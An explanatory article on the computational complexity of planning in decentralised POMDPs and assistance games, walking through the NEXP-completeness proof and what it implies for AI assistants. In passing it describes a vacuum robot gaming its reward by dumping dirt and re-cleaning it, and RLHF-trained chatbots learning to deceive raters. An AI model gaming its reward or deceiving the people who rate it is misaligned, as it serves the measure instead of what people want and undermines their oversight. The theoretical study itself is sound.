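# How hard it is to compute optimal cooperation under partial observation, and what that means for AI assistants

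## Assistance as a planning problem for two decision makers

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who act in the same environment toward a goal that only the person knows. They form a team because both receive the same reward, and their best pair of strategies is the one that earns the most reward on average over the goals the person might have. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people actually want, have proposed the model as a basis for building assistants. Whether anyone can compute the best pair of strategies is a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory they require as they grow. Theorists have studied that question for teams in general since at least the early 1980s, and most of the tools for answering it come from their work.

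### One kitchen, three models

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small cooking task in which a human and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and the human is assumed to be unable to tell it, to represent the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. At each step, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the recipe the human wants and 0 otherwise.

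Suppose, to begin with, that a single controller knows the recipe and moves both cooks' hands. Its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple

$$\langle S, A, T, R, h \rangle .$$

$S$ is the set of states, where each state here consists of the wanted recipe and the amount of each ingredient already on the table. $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and the horizon $h$ is the number of steps. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a controller sees the state, its policy, the rule by which it acts, therefore needs only that state and the number of steps left.

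Now let the human cook for herself, by habit. She picks each ingredient by what she wants and what is already on the table, and pays no attention to what the robot may do. The robot is then the only decision maker and she is part of its environment. But the recipe is a component of the state and the robot cannot see it, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP). A POMDP adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o \mid a, s')$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. In place of the state, the agent works with a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states given everything it has observed. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into

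$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)} .$$

In the kitchen, the robot observes the human's actions and is uncertain only about the recipe. Suppose it starts by considering a sandwich and soup equally likely. A human who wants a sandwich always begins with bread, while one who wants soup begins with bread half the time and with tomatoes otherwise. Seeing bread raises the robot's probability for the sandwich from 1/2 to 2/3, and seeing tomatoes lowers it to 0. The robot's belief includes all the information from the past that is relevant to the future, so an optimal POMDP policy can map beliefs to actions.

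A real person does pay attention to her helper. She may choose an ingredient because of what the robot will infer from it, and then her behaviour depends on the robot's policy as much as the robot's depends on hers. The general model for a team of this kind is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. For two agents, and close to the form that Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use, it is the tuple

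$$\langle S, A_1, A_2, T, R, \Omega_1, \Omega_2, O, h, b_0 \rangle .$$

Agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and observations $\Omega_i$. The transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ and the single team reward $R(s, a_1, a_2)$ depend on both agents' actions. When actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ lead to state $s'$, agent 1 observes $o_1$ and agent 2 observes $o_2$ with joint probability $O(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, a_2, s')$. The starting state is drawn from $b_0$. Suppose the human can look into the fridge and the robot into the store cupboard. Each then knows something about the ingredients that the other doesn't, and neither can act on the other's information unless some action reveals it.

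A Dec-POMDP is a Dec-MDP if the two agents' observations together always determine the state. The kitchen with the fridge and cupboard is a Dec-MDP if nothing else is hidden, because the human observes the recipe and the contents of the fridge, and the robot observes the rest. If the kitchen also had an oven whose true temperature neither cook could read, the problem would still be a Dec-POMDP but no longer a Dec-MDP.

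A local policy $\pi_i$ maps the sequence of observations that agent $i$ has received so far to an action. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is one local policy for each agent, and its value is the expected total reward:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t}) \,\middle|\, \pi, b_0 \right].$$

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, compute this number by a recursion. Write $\bar{o} = (\bar{o}_1, \bar{o}_2)$ for the two observation histories and $\pi(\bar{o})$ for the two actions that the local policies choose. Then

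$$V_\pi(s, \bar{o}) = R(s, \pi(\bar{o})) + \sum_{s'} \sum_{o} P(s', o \mid s, \pi(\bar{o}))\, V_\pi(s', \bar{o}o),$$

with nothing left to add after the last step, and $V(\pi)$ is the average of $V_\pi$ over the starting states with both histories empty. Oliehoek and colleagues also prove that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. That is why observations alone suffice as input: an agent that never randomises can reconstruct its own past actions from them.

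Two joint policies for the kitchen show what the value measures. Suppose the cooks have two steps and the recipes are equally likely. In the first policy, the human starts with bread whichever meal she wants, and the robot starts with meat. A sandwich then needs one more unit of bread, so one cook must stand idle, but soup needs two units of tomatoes, so both must work. The robot has learned nothing about which meal she wants and has to guess. The value is 1/2, and no other policy for the robot does better against that human. In the second policy, she starts with tomatoes when she wants soup and bread when she wants a sandwich, and the robot still starts with meat. If the robot sees tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes while she adds bread. If it sees bread, it stands idle while she adds the second slice. Both meals come out right, so the value is 1. Bread and tomatoes are equally good first steps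 in making the soup, and differ only in what the robot can learn from them.

Members of such a team cannot maintain a belief over states as an agent in a POMDP does. Updating that belief by Bayes' rule requires both agents' actions and observations, and each agent has only its own while acting. An agent could try to model its partner, but the partner is also modelling it, and the regress has no natural end. Planners therefore let each agent's policy depend on its whole history of actions and observations. Policies that react only to the latest observation are far fewer and easier to search, but Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that they can be arbitrarily worse.

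### The assistance game and its origin

In an assistance game the private knowledge is the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game, under the name in their title (CIRL for short), as

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle .$$

$S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, fixes the reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that counts. In the kitchen $\Theta$ has two members. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The human observes $\theta$ at the outset and the robot never does. At every step both see the world state, choose their actions,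 observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The aim is the pair of policies that maximises

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta) \right],$$

where the human's policy may depend on $\theta$ and the robot's may not.

This game becomes a Dec-POMDP if $\theta$ is a fixed component of the state and an initial observation reveals it only to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a POMDP because $\theta$ is the only private information. If the players also have private observations of the world, as with the fridge and the cupboard, the problem is a partially observable assistance game.

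The details vary between papers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human move first within each step, so that the robot can respond at once. The parameter can also be much richer than a choice between two meals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that for a programming assistant it could be the set of tests the finished code should pass. In that paper's experiments, an assistant helps to build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

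The model has a precursor in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which sought a common theory for software that sorts email or helps people with disabilities through their daily chores. Its hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP in which the only hidden part of the state is the user's goal, drawn from a finite set such as the dishes she might cook or the folders she might open. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything she does and can usually choose to do nothing. The hidden-goal MDP also specifies the user's behaviour as a fixed rule, not necessarily a good one, that gives the probability of each of her actions in each state under each goal.

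Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came to the problem from alignment. People misstate their objectives, and a capable machine will optimise the misstated version. The paper's textbook example is a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning, whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with inverse reinforcement learning, which could spare people from stating objectives by inferring a reward function from their behaviour. First, a robot that watches a person in the morning and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will seek coffee for itself, when it ought to fetch coffee for the person. Second, the method assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as though nobody were learning from her, which leaves no room for explaining, showing or slowing down.

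In their game, the robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, but the robot is uncertain what that reward is. The game also makes the human a player, whereas Fern and colleagues had modeled her as part of the environment. Because she shares the robot's reward, she has a reason to teach the robot what it is.

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast the proposal with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots in which a model learns to produce the answers that human raters prefer. Raters can be fooled, so this training can reward deception, and a system that seeks a high rating for each single answer has little incentive to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on $\theta$ rather than on anyone's report of it. Fooling the human does not in itself increase the reward, and a question that removes a doubt can be worth the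 time it takes. This argument applies to policies that maximise $J$ under a sound prior. If $P_0$ gives the person's real goal a probability of zero, no observation will raise it, and a policy that only approximates the maximum may lack these advantages.

### Who computes the policy and who carries it out

Finding a joint policy and acting on it are separate steps. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that planning happens in advance and in one place, using the whole model. The planner then gives each agent its policy, and each agent acts using the joint policy and its own history. Amato describes the same division in machine learning as centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use information, such as the true state, that the agents won't have when they act. So "decentralised" describes how the agents act. The hardness results concern the planner's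 task of finding two policies that work well when carried out separately, which is hard even with a complete description of the problem.

For an assistant, the developer's computers would do the planning before release, or the assistant would plan while it works, though Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call exact planning of that kind intractable in general. The assistant can then simply follow its half of the joint policy, but the developer can't install the other half in the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the optimal pair of policies is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human observed $\theta$, and that computing this pair differs from solving the game in practice. In the kitchen example, a robot following its half of the better joint policy takes bread as a sign that the user wants a sandwich. If the user starts every meal with bread, the robot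 spoils every soup, and the value falls back to 1/2, the same as guessing. The developer must therefore either assume that people will follow their half or predict what they will do instead, and this choice changes the planning problem.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory is framed around yes-or-no questions, so an optimisation problem has to be rephrased as one. Bernstein and colleagues add a threshold $K$ to the description of the planning problem and ask whether some joint policy has a value of at least $K$. Finding the best achievable value is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who knew that value could simply compare it with $K$. Conversely, an algorithm that answered the question for any $K$ could narrow down the best value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

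An instance of the problem is one particular set of tables for $T$, $R$ and $O$ with a horizon and a threshold, and its size $n$ is the length of that description. The classes that matter here are these:

- P: problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in $n$.
- NP: problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given a suitable certificate. If the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, the assignment is the certificate.
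- PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning at most $2^{n^k}$ steps for some constant $k$.
- NEXP: problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in exponential time, given a certificate that may itself be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. Most believe that P differs from NP and that EXP differs from NEXP, but no one had proved either when Bernstein and colleagues wrote their paper.

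A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a procedure that converts every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. If the conversion takes polynomial time, a fast method for Y yields a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. (For the class P, the conversion has to meet a stricter limit, on memory.) A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

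For horizons shorter than the number of states, the threshold question is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs, and Bernstein and colleagues proved it NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP. If EXP and NEXP differ, which is unproven, no exponential-time algorithm does either. Both statements concern the worst case, and a NEXP-complete problem can still have many easy instances.

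### Counting policies

The certificate for a Dec-POMDP is the joint policy, written as one table per agent with a line for every observation history. For example, an agent with two possible observations and two actions might act for five steps. It has one possible history before its first action, when it has observed nothing, and then 2, 4, 8 and 16 before the next four, for a total of 31. Each line can hold either action, so there are $2^{31}$ possible tables, a little over two billion. If the human and the assistant each have this many tables, they have $2^{31} \times 2^{31} = 2^{62}$ joint policies, about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$.

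| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 5 | 31 | about $2.1 \times 10^{9}$ | about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 6 | 63 | about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$ | about $8.5 \times 10^{37}$ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies a second would get through the four-step problem in about a second. The five-step problem would take it 146 years, and the six-step problem about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ years. For $m$ agents with $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations each (and at least two observations), the number of deterministic joint policies is

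$$|A|^{\,m\,(|\Omega|^h - 1)/(|\Omega| - 1)} .$$

The number of joint policies is doubly exponential in the horizon $h$. Evaluating each one takes on the order of $|S| \cdot |\Omega|^{mh}$ operations, according to Oliehoek and colleagues.

Amato offers counts like these as an intuition for the complexity classes. An MDP has only $|A|^{|S|}$ policies that map states to actions, a POMDP policy is a table that assigns an action to each history, and a Dec-POMDP needs one such table for each agent. But the number of policies does not determine the complexity class. In the five-step example, a single controller that sees both agents' observations and chooses both actions has four joint observations and four joint actions, hence 341 histories and $4^{341}$ policies. That is about $2 \times 10^{205}$, compared with $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ for the two separate agents, yet the controller's problem is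 an ordinary POMDP and lies in PSPACE.

The controller can work back from the last step and pick the best action for each history separately, without comparing whole policies. It can go through the tree of histories one branch at a time, so it needs memory for little more than one branch. Separated agents cannot plan this way, because the right action for the assistant after a given history depends on what the human would do after each of the histories she may have had. The assistant cannot tell these histories apart, so it has to choose one action for all of them.

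## Why planning for two agents with private observations is NEXP-complete

In 1982 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis published an early hardness result for team problems with only one decision. Each of two members observes one signal from a finite list and then chooses one action, and the team's loss depends on both signals and both actions. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some pair of rules for choosing actions keeps the expected loss below a given limit. They later pointed out that controlling an MDP with separate agents must be at least NP-hard, since the single-decision problem is its one-step case.

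The description of the one-step problem lists every signal, so each member's rule is a table no longer than the description, and a computer can quickly check any proposed pair of tables. With many steps, a policy table needs a line for every observation history, so it can be exponentially longer than the description.

Bernstein and colleagues proved in a 2000 conference paper that the complexity rises accordingly, from NP to NEXP. In 2002 they published a stronger version with Robert Givan. It shows that, for any fixed number of agents from two upwards and any horizon shorter than the number of states, deciding whether some joint policy has a value of at least $K$ is NEXP-complete for both Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs. The proof shows that the problem belongs to NEXP, which is fairly easy, and that every problem in NEXP reduces to it, which takes up most of the paper.

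### Checking a joint policy in exponential time

The certificate is the joint policy, written as one table per agent with a line for each observation history. If the horizon is shorter than $|S|$, every observation history is too, and an agent with at least two possible observations has fewer than $|\Omega|^{|S|}$ histories. The problem description lists all states and observations, so neither $|S|$ nor $|\Omega|$ exceeds its length $n$. Each agent's table therefore has fewer than $n^n = 2^{n \log n}$ lines, which a computer can read in exponential time.

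We can check the policy's value by imagining an observer who sees both agents' observations but takes no action. The policy fixes what both agents do after every pair of histories, so the observer can use Bayes' rule, as the lone agent in a POMDP does, to compute a belief for each pair. These beliefs are the states of a new MDP, the belief MDP. It is exponentially large, but in exponential time a computer can calculate its transition probabilities and expected rewards, add up the rewards from the last step backwards, and compare the total with $K$.

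The argument needs the limit on the horizon because even a very long horizon takes few digits to write. A horizon of one million fits into 20 binary digits, yet an agent with two observations that acts for a million steps has about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ histories. The horizon can therefore be exponential in the length of the description, which makes the certificate doubly exponential. States are listed one by one, so a horizon below $|S|$ is also smaller than the description, and the certificate stays at most exponential. Bernstein and colleagues call the restriction unusual and leave the exact complexity for arbitrary horizons open. The restriction doesn't weaken the hardness half of the theorem, because the general problem is at least as hard as its short-horizon cases.

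### A puzzle with a short description and a huge board

Every NEXP problem reduces to planning for two agents if one NEXP-complete problem does. Bernstein and colleagues used the tiling problem. An instance consists of a number $N$ written in binary, a set $L$ of tile types, a list $H$ of the pairs that may stand side by side and a list $V$ of the pairs that may stand one above the other. The problem is to decide whether an $N \times N$ board can be filled, using each type any number of times, so that tile-0 lies in the corner $(0,0)$ and every pair of neighbours appears in the relevant list.

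Tiling is NEXP-complete because a board can record a computation. Each row holds the contents of a computer's memory at one step, and the lists permit only legal changes from one row to the next. Choosing the tiles corresponds to choosing a certificate. Since $N$ is written in binary, a few digits can describe an enormous board. For example, $N = 2^{20}$ takes 21 digits to write and gives a board with $2^{40}$ cells, about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$.

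The reduction has to turn the puzzle into a planning problem in time polynomial in the length of the puzzle's description, so it cannot create a state for every cell. In the 2000 construction, the environment draws two cells at random, bit by bit, and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile type for its cell without knowing the other's cell or answer. If the cells are the same, the types must match, and if they are neighbours, the types must form a permitted pair. An agent shown the corner cell must answer tile-0. The team receives 0 if its answers obey these rules and −1 otherwise.

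Agents that agree beforehand on a consistent tiling always receive 0. Conversely, if a joint policy never loses a point, the rule about identical cells forces both agents to use the same tiling, and the other rules ensure that this tiling is consistent. So the best expected reward is 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

To apply the rules, the environment needs only the relation between the two cells. A small automaton, a machine with a finite set of internal states, can compute this relation as the bits arrive. For example, suppose it tests whether the second cell is one to the right of the first, reading the lowest bit first. Adding one to a binary number turns the 1s at its low end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. The automaton therefore checks for zero or more pairs (1,0), then one pair (0,1), then only equal pairs. The number of states it needs is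 proportional to $\log N$ (logarithms here are to base 2).

This relation is part of the state, and neither agent may see it before answering. If both knew that their cells were neighbours, for example, they could answer with a permitted pair chosen in advance and ignore the rest of the board. But in a Dec-MDP the agents' observations together must reveal the state, so the construction proves hardness only for Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues extended it by adding a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, so it cannot affect the outcome. This settled the complexity of Dec-MDPs with three or more agents. Adding such an agent to an ordinary POMDP gives a two-agent Dec-MDP, which shows that the two-agent case is PSPACE-hard. In 2000 nobody knew whether it was any harder than that.

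### Five phases for two agents

The 2002 construction closes the gap by computing the relation only after the agents have answered, when seeing it no longer helps them. By then the environment has no record of the cells, because a board of side $2^{20}$ has $2^{80}$ pairs of cells, about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, and a state set that distinguished them all would be far too large. The agents do remember their own cells, because their policies depend on their whole histories. They therefore have to report the cells back to the environment, which needs a way to detect false reports.

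| Phase | Steps | Steps for side $2^{20}$ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 1 | 1 | The environment chooses one bit of each agent's future cell, both its position and its value, and stores it. |
| Generate | $2 \log N + 1$ | 41 | The environment draws the other bits at random and shows each agent its own cell, one bit at a time. |
| Query | 1 | 1 | Each agent names a tile type for its cell. |
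| Echo | $2 \log N$ | 40 | Each agent repeats its cell bit by bit. A false report of the stored bit costs a point. |
| Test | 1 | 1 | The team loses a point if the two tile types break a rule that applies to the echoed cells. |

The horizon is $4 \log N + 4$, which for this board is $4 \cdot 20 + 4 = 84$ steps.

The stored bits take the place of the missing record. Agent 1 does not know which bit of its own cell the environment has kept, so it risks losing a point with every false report. At least one agent must see each stored bit for the problem to be a Dec-MDP, so the construction shows each agent the stored bit of the other's cell. Each agent also sees the latest bit of its own cell and, later, the tile type it has named. Both agents see everything else in the state, including the relation between the echoed cells, so together they see the whole state at every step.

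Bernstein and colleagues trace one run on a board of side 4, where a cell has four bits, two for each coordinate. Agent 1 receives the cell (1,1) as the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, and agent 2 receives (2,1) as 0, 1, 1, 0. In the query phase, agent 1 names tile-0 and agent 2 names tile-1. Both then echo their bits correctly. The resulting pairs, (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0), match the pattern for "one cell to the right", so the test phase checks that tile-0 may stand to the left of tile-1. The stored bits are the third bit of agent 1's cell and the second bit of agent 2's. Agent 1 could therefore have misreported its first bit without penalty, but it had no way of knowing that.

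The number of states grows roughly as $(\log N)^5$ times the square of the number of tile types. A computer can therefore write down the whole Dec-MDP in time polynomial in the length of the puzzle's description, as a reduction requires.

### Why only a consistent tiling scores zero

If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can agree on one in advance, answer from it, echo truthfully and never lose a point. The time needed to find the solution doesn't matter, because the threshold question is only whether a good enough joint policy exists.

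The other direction takes more work. If a joint policy has an expected reward of zero, it never loses a point in any run that could occur, because no reward in the game is positive. Bernstein and colleagues use three claims to extract a consistent tiling from such a policy.

**Claim 1: both agents echo truthfully.** Suppose the first false report comes from agent 1, at the seventh bit of its cell. Only agent 2 sees which bit the environment has stored, and it has had no way to tell agent 1. The tile type agent 2 named is hidden from agent 1. Both agents see the relation computed from the echoes, but agent 2 has so far echoed its true bits, regardless of which bit was stored. So in another, equally likely run, agent 1 observes the same things and the stored bit is the seventh. Agent 1 makes the same false report in that run and the team loses a point, which contradicts the assumption. On the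 board of side $2^{20}$, the first false bit is the stored one with probability 1/40, which is enough because the threshold is zero.

**Claim 2: the agents answer from a single tiling.** Each agent has seen one bit of the other's cell. If that bit differs from the same bit of its own cell, the agent knows that the cells are different and may be able to depart from the tiling safely. If the bits agree, the other agent might have the same cell, and Bernstein and colleagues call the query "dangerous". Take any cell $c$, any history in which $c$ is a dangerous query for agent 1, and any history in which it is a dangerous query for agent 2. Each agent has seen a bit that matches $c$, so both histories can occur in the same run. In that run the agents truthfully echo the same cell, so the test phase requires the same tile type from both. This holds for every such pair of histories, so both agents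 must give the same answer to every dangerous query about $c$, whichever bit they have seen. Call that answer $f(c)$.

**Claim 3: the tiling $f$ is consistent.** Two neighbours in a row have the same vertical coordinate, and two neighbours in a column have the same horizontal one, so on the large board any two neighbours share at least 20 bits. The environment may store one of these shared bits for both agents. Both queries are then dangerous, so the agents answer with $f$, and the test phase compares their answers. If the lists did not permit that pair of tiles, the team would lose a point in a run that can occur. The same reasoning shows that tile-0 is in the corner. So any joint policy with an expected reward of zero yields a solution to the puzzle, and if the puzzle has no solution, every joint policy has an expected reward below zero.

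The shortfall can be extremely small. Suppose the agents follow a tiling with one forbidden pair of neighbours. They lose a point only if the environment gives the first of those two cells to agent 1 and the second to agent 2, which happens with probability $2^{-80}$. Their expected reward is about $-8 \times 10^{-25}$, and the answer to the threshold question is still no. The theorem concerns the exact optimum and doesn't settle how close a fast algorithm can come to it.

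### Acting on what the other agent might have seen

This game would be trivial for a single controller that saw both cells. For each pair of cells, it could work out the relation and name any two tile types that satisfy the rule, regardless of its answers for other pairs. It would score zero even if the puzzle had no solution, provided $H$ and $V$ each contained at least one pair.

When the agents are separate, the planner cannot choose their answers one cell at a time. Agent 1's answer for a cell must fit agent 2's answers for that cell and the cells next to it. Those answers must in turn fit agent 1's answers for their neighbours, and so on across the board. The planner must therefore choose about $10^{12}$ answers together for a game that lasts 84 steps. Doubling the side of the board adds four steps and quadruples the number of cells.

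The problem is hard because the agents cannot share information before they answer. Noise is not the cause, since after the random draws of the first two phases, the agents' actions determine everything in the game, their observations are exact, and together they always see the full state. Conflict is not the cause either, because they share every reward. An algorithm that James Ooi and colleagues published in 1996 gives an idea of how much sharing information helps. It assumes that all agents share their information every $k$ steps, and the number of states it has to handle grows doubly exponentially with $k$.

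The kitchen with the fridge and the cupboard has the same structure, but it has so few possible contents that a planner can work through the combinations. The worst case arises when private observations accumulate over many steps and the right response to each history depends on the responses to other histories. Limiting who observes what, and when, can remove these dependencies and lower the complexity class.

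The jump from PSPACE for POMDPs to NEXP for Dec-POMDPs has an earlier parallel in interactive proofs. In a 1991 paper, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that an examiner limited to polynomial time can verify the yes-answers of any problem in NEXP by questioning two all-powerful provers who cannot communicate. With a single prover, the examiner can do this only for problems in PSPACE. In the tiling game, too, questioning two parties separately can expose an inconsistency that one party could hide.

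### What is proved and what is assumed

No polynomial-time algorithm solves every two-agent Dec-MDP, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Through the tiling reduction, such an algorithm would solve every NEXP problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NEXP. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, rules that out because it shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time.

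The same reasoning rules out many superpolynomial running times. For some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, every algorithm for the problem needs more than $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ steps on infinitely many instances. Bernstein and colleagues could not prove such a bound for POMDPs, because nobody knew whether P and PSPACE differ.

The stronger statement, that exponential time is not enough either, depends on the conjecture that EXP and NEXP differ. Trying every joint policy takes doubly exponential time, which the 2000 paper described as most likely unavoidable. The journal version, as Bernstein and colleagues summarise it, makes the more careful claim that the problems require "superexponential time" if EXP ≠ NEXP, which leaves room for something between exponential and doubly exponential. Even without the conjecture, the theorem means that a developer cannot build an exact planner that is fast on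 every team problem. The conjecture affects only how bad the worst case is.

A proof of EXP ≠ NEXP would also prove P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP. Any problem in NEXP has certificates that a computer can check in $2^{n^k}$ steps for some constant $k$. If each input is padded with $2^{n^k}$ meaningless symbols, the check takes polynomial time in the length of the padded input, so the padded problem is in NP. If P = NP, the padded problem is also in P, and a computer can solve the original problem in time polynomial in $2^{n^k}$, which is exponential in $n$. The converse is not known, so a proof of P ≠ NP could leave open whether EXP ≠ NEXP.

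Both conjectures were still unproved at the end of November 2026, despite a run of AI-generated proofs in complexity theory. One of them proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Computational Complexity blog post of 24 November, that this result does not carry over to P versus NP because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation. He considered P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". On the same day, Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 28 November, Basu and Sabin still treated the question as open in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), and quoted Aaronson's newer view that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

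Widely believed assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses that theorists had used to argue that other problems were hard. The hypotheses concerned the least time needed to find three numbers that add up to zero and to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. The NEXP-hardness of team planning cannot be refuted this way, because it has been proved, but the conjecture that EXP and NEXP differ could be.

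One refutation from the same month does bear on that conjecture. OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which put a lower limit on the time needed to test whether certain logical formulas can be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed. If a standard theoretical machine can check the certificates for a problem in $T$ steps, an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem in

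$$2^{O\left(T (\log\log T)^3 / \sqrt{\log T}\right)}$$

steps. For NEXP, $T$ is itself exponential. Writing it as $2^m$, where $m$ is polynomial in the length of the input, turns the exponent into $2^m (\log m)^3/\sqrt{m}$, up to a constant factor. That is a real saving over $2^m$ for large $m$, but the total is still doubly exponential. To put NEXP inside EXP, someone would have to reduce the exponent to a polynomial in $m$.

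The problem is harder still if the agents act forever, and this too is proven without relying on any conjecture. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the threshold question for infinite-horizon POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every instance, however long it runs. Their result covers several ways of adding up rewards, including discounted totals like the one in the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so the infinite-horizon problem for Dec-POMDPs is undecidable too. Bernstein and colleagues extend this to two-agent Dec-MDPs by adding a second agent that sees the state but can do nothing.

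With discounting, a planner that accepts a small error can avoid the undecidable question by ignoring everything after some step. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and the discount factor is 0.95, all rewards after step 149 together are worth less than 0.01. The planner then has a finite problem of 149 steps, but the NEXP-hardness of exact planning still applies to it.

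## Finding the complexity class of a given assistance problem

A proposal for an AI assistant rarely needs the full generality of a Dec-POMDP, and some restrictions on who observes what make planning much easier. Five questions bring out the restrictions that theorists have studied:

1. Does either side observe anything about the world that the other does not?
2. Do such observations keep arriving, or does each side get them only once?
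3. Can the two sides tell each other everything they observe, at no cost?
4. Do one side's actions affect the other side's state or observations?
5. Do they make one decision or many?

If a proposal meets the conditions for an easier class, every instance of it is at most as hard as that class. A proposal that meets none of these conditions may still be easier than the general problem.

### Private observations of the world

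When the reward parameter θ is the only private information, the game reduces to a POMDP and lies in PSPACE. A partially observable assistance game adds private observations of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that this game is computationally equivalent to a two-agent Dec-POMDP. Finding an optimal pair of policies is therefore NEXP-hard.

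The proof takes one step. Take any two-agent Dec-POMDP, call one agent the human and the other the assistant, and let $\Theta$ contain a single parameter $\theta_0$ with

$$R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta_0) = R(s, a_1, a_2).$$

Any two-agent Dec-POMDP can be converted into a partially observable assistance game with the same policies and values, so a fast planner for these games would also solve every two-agent Dec-POMDP quickly. Conversely, adding θ to the state turns any such game into a Dec-POMDP. The threshold question is therefore NEXP-complete for horizons shorter than the number of states.

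With only one possible θ, the assistant knows exactly what the human wants. The hardness then comes entirely from the private observations, so better methods for learning preferences would not remove it. The problem remains hard even if the human and the assistant together observe the whole state, because Bernstein and colleagues' theorem also covers Dec-MDPs.

All of this assumes a single shared reward, so it doesn't cover two user-assistant pairs that bargain with each other. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, studied whether one team has a joint policy with positive expected reward whenever the other team's policy also has positive expected reward. He proved that this question is complete for NEXP<sup>NP</sup>, the class of problems that a NEXP procedure can solve if it can also get the answer to any NP question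 in one step.

### How much stays private

*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) divides what an agent knows into common information, which all the agents have, and private information. A planner can then imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a table listing an action for each possible value of its private information. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP in which each action is a pair of tables.

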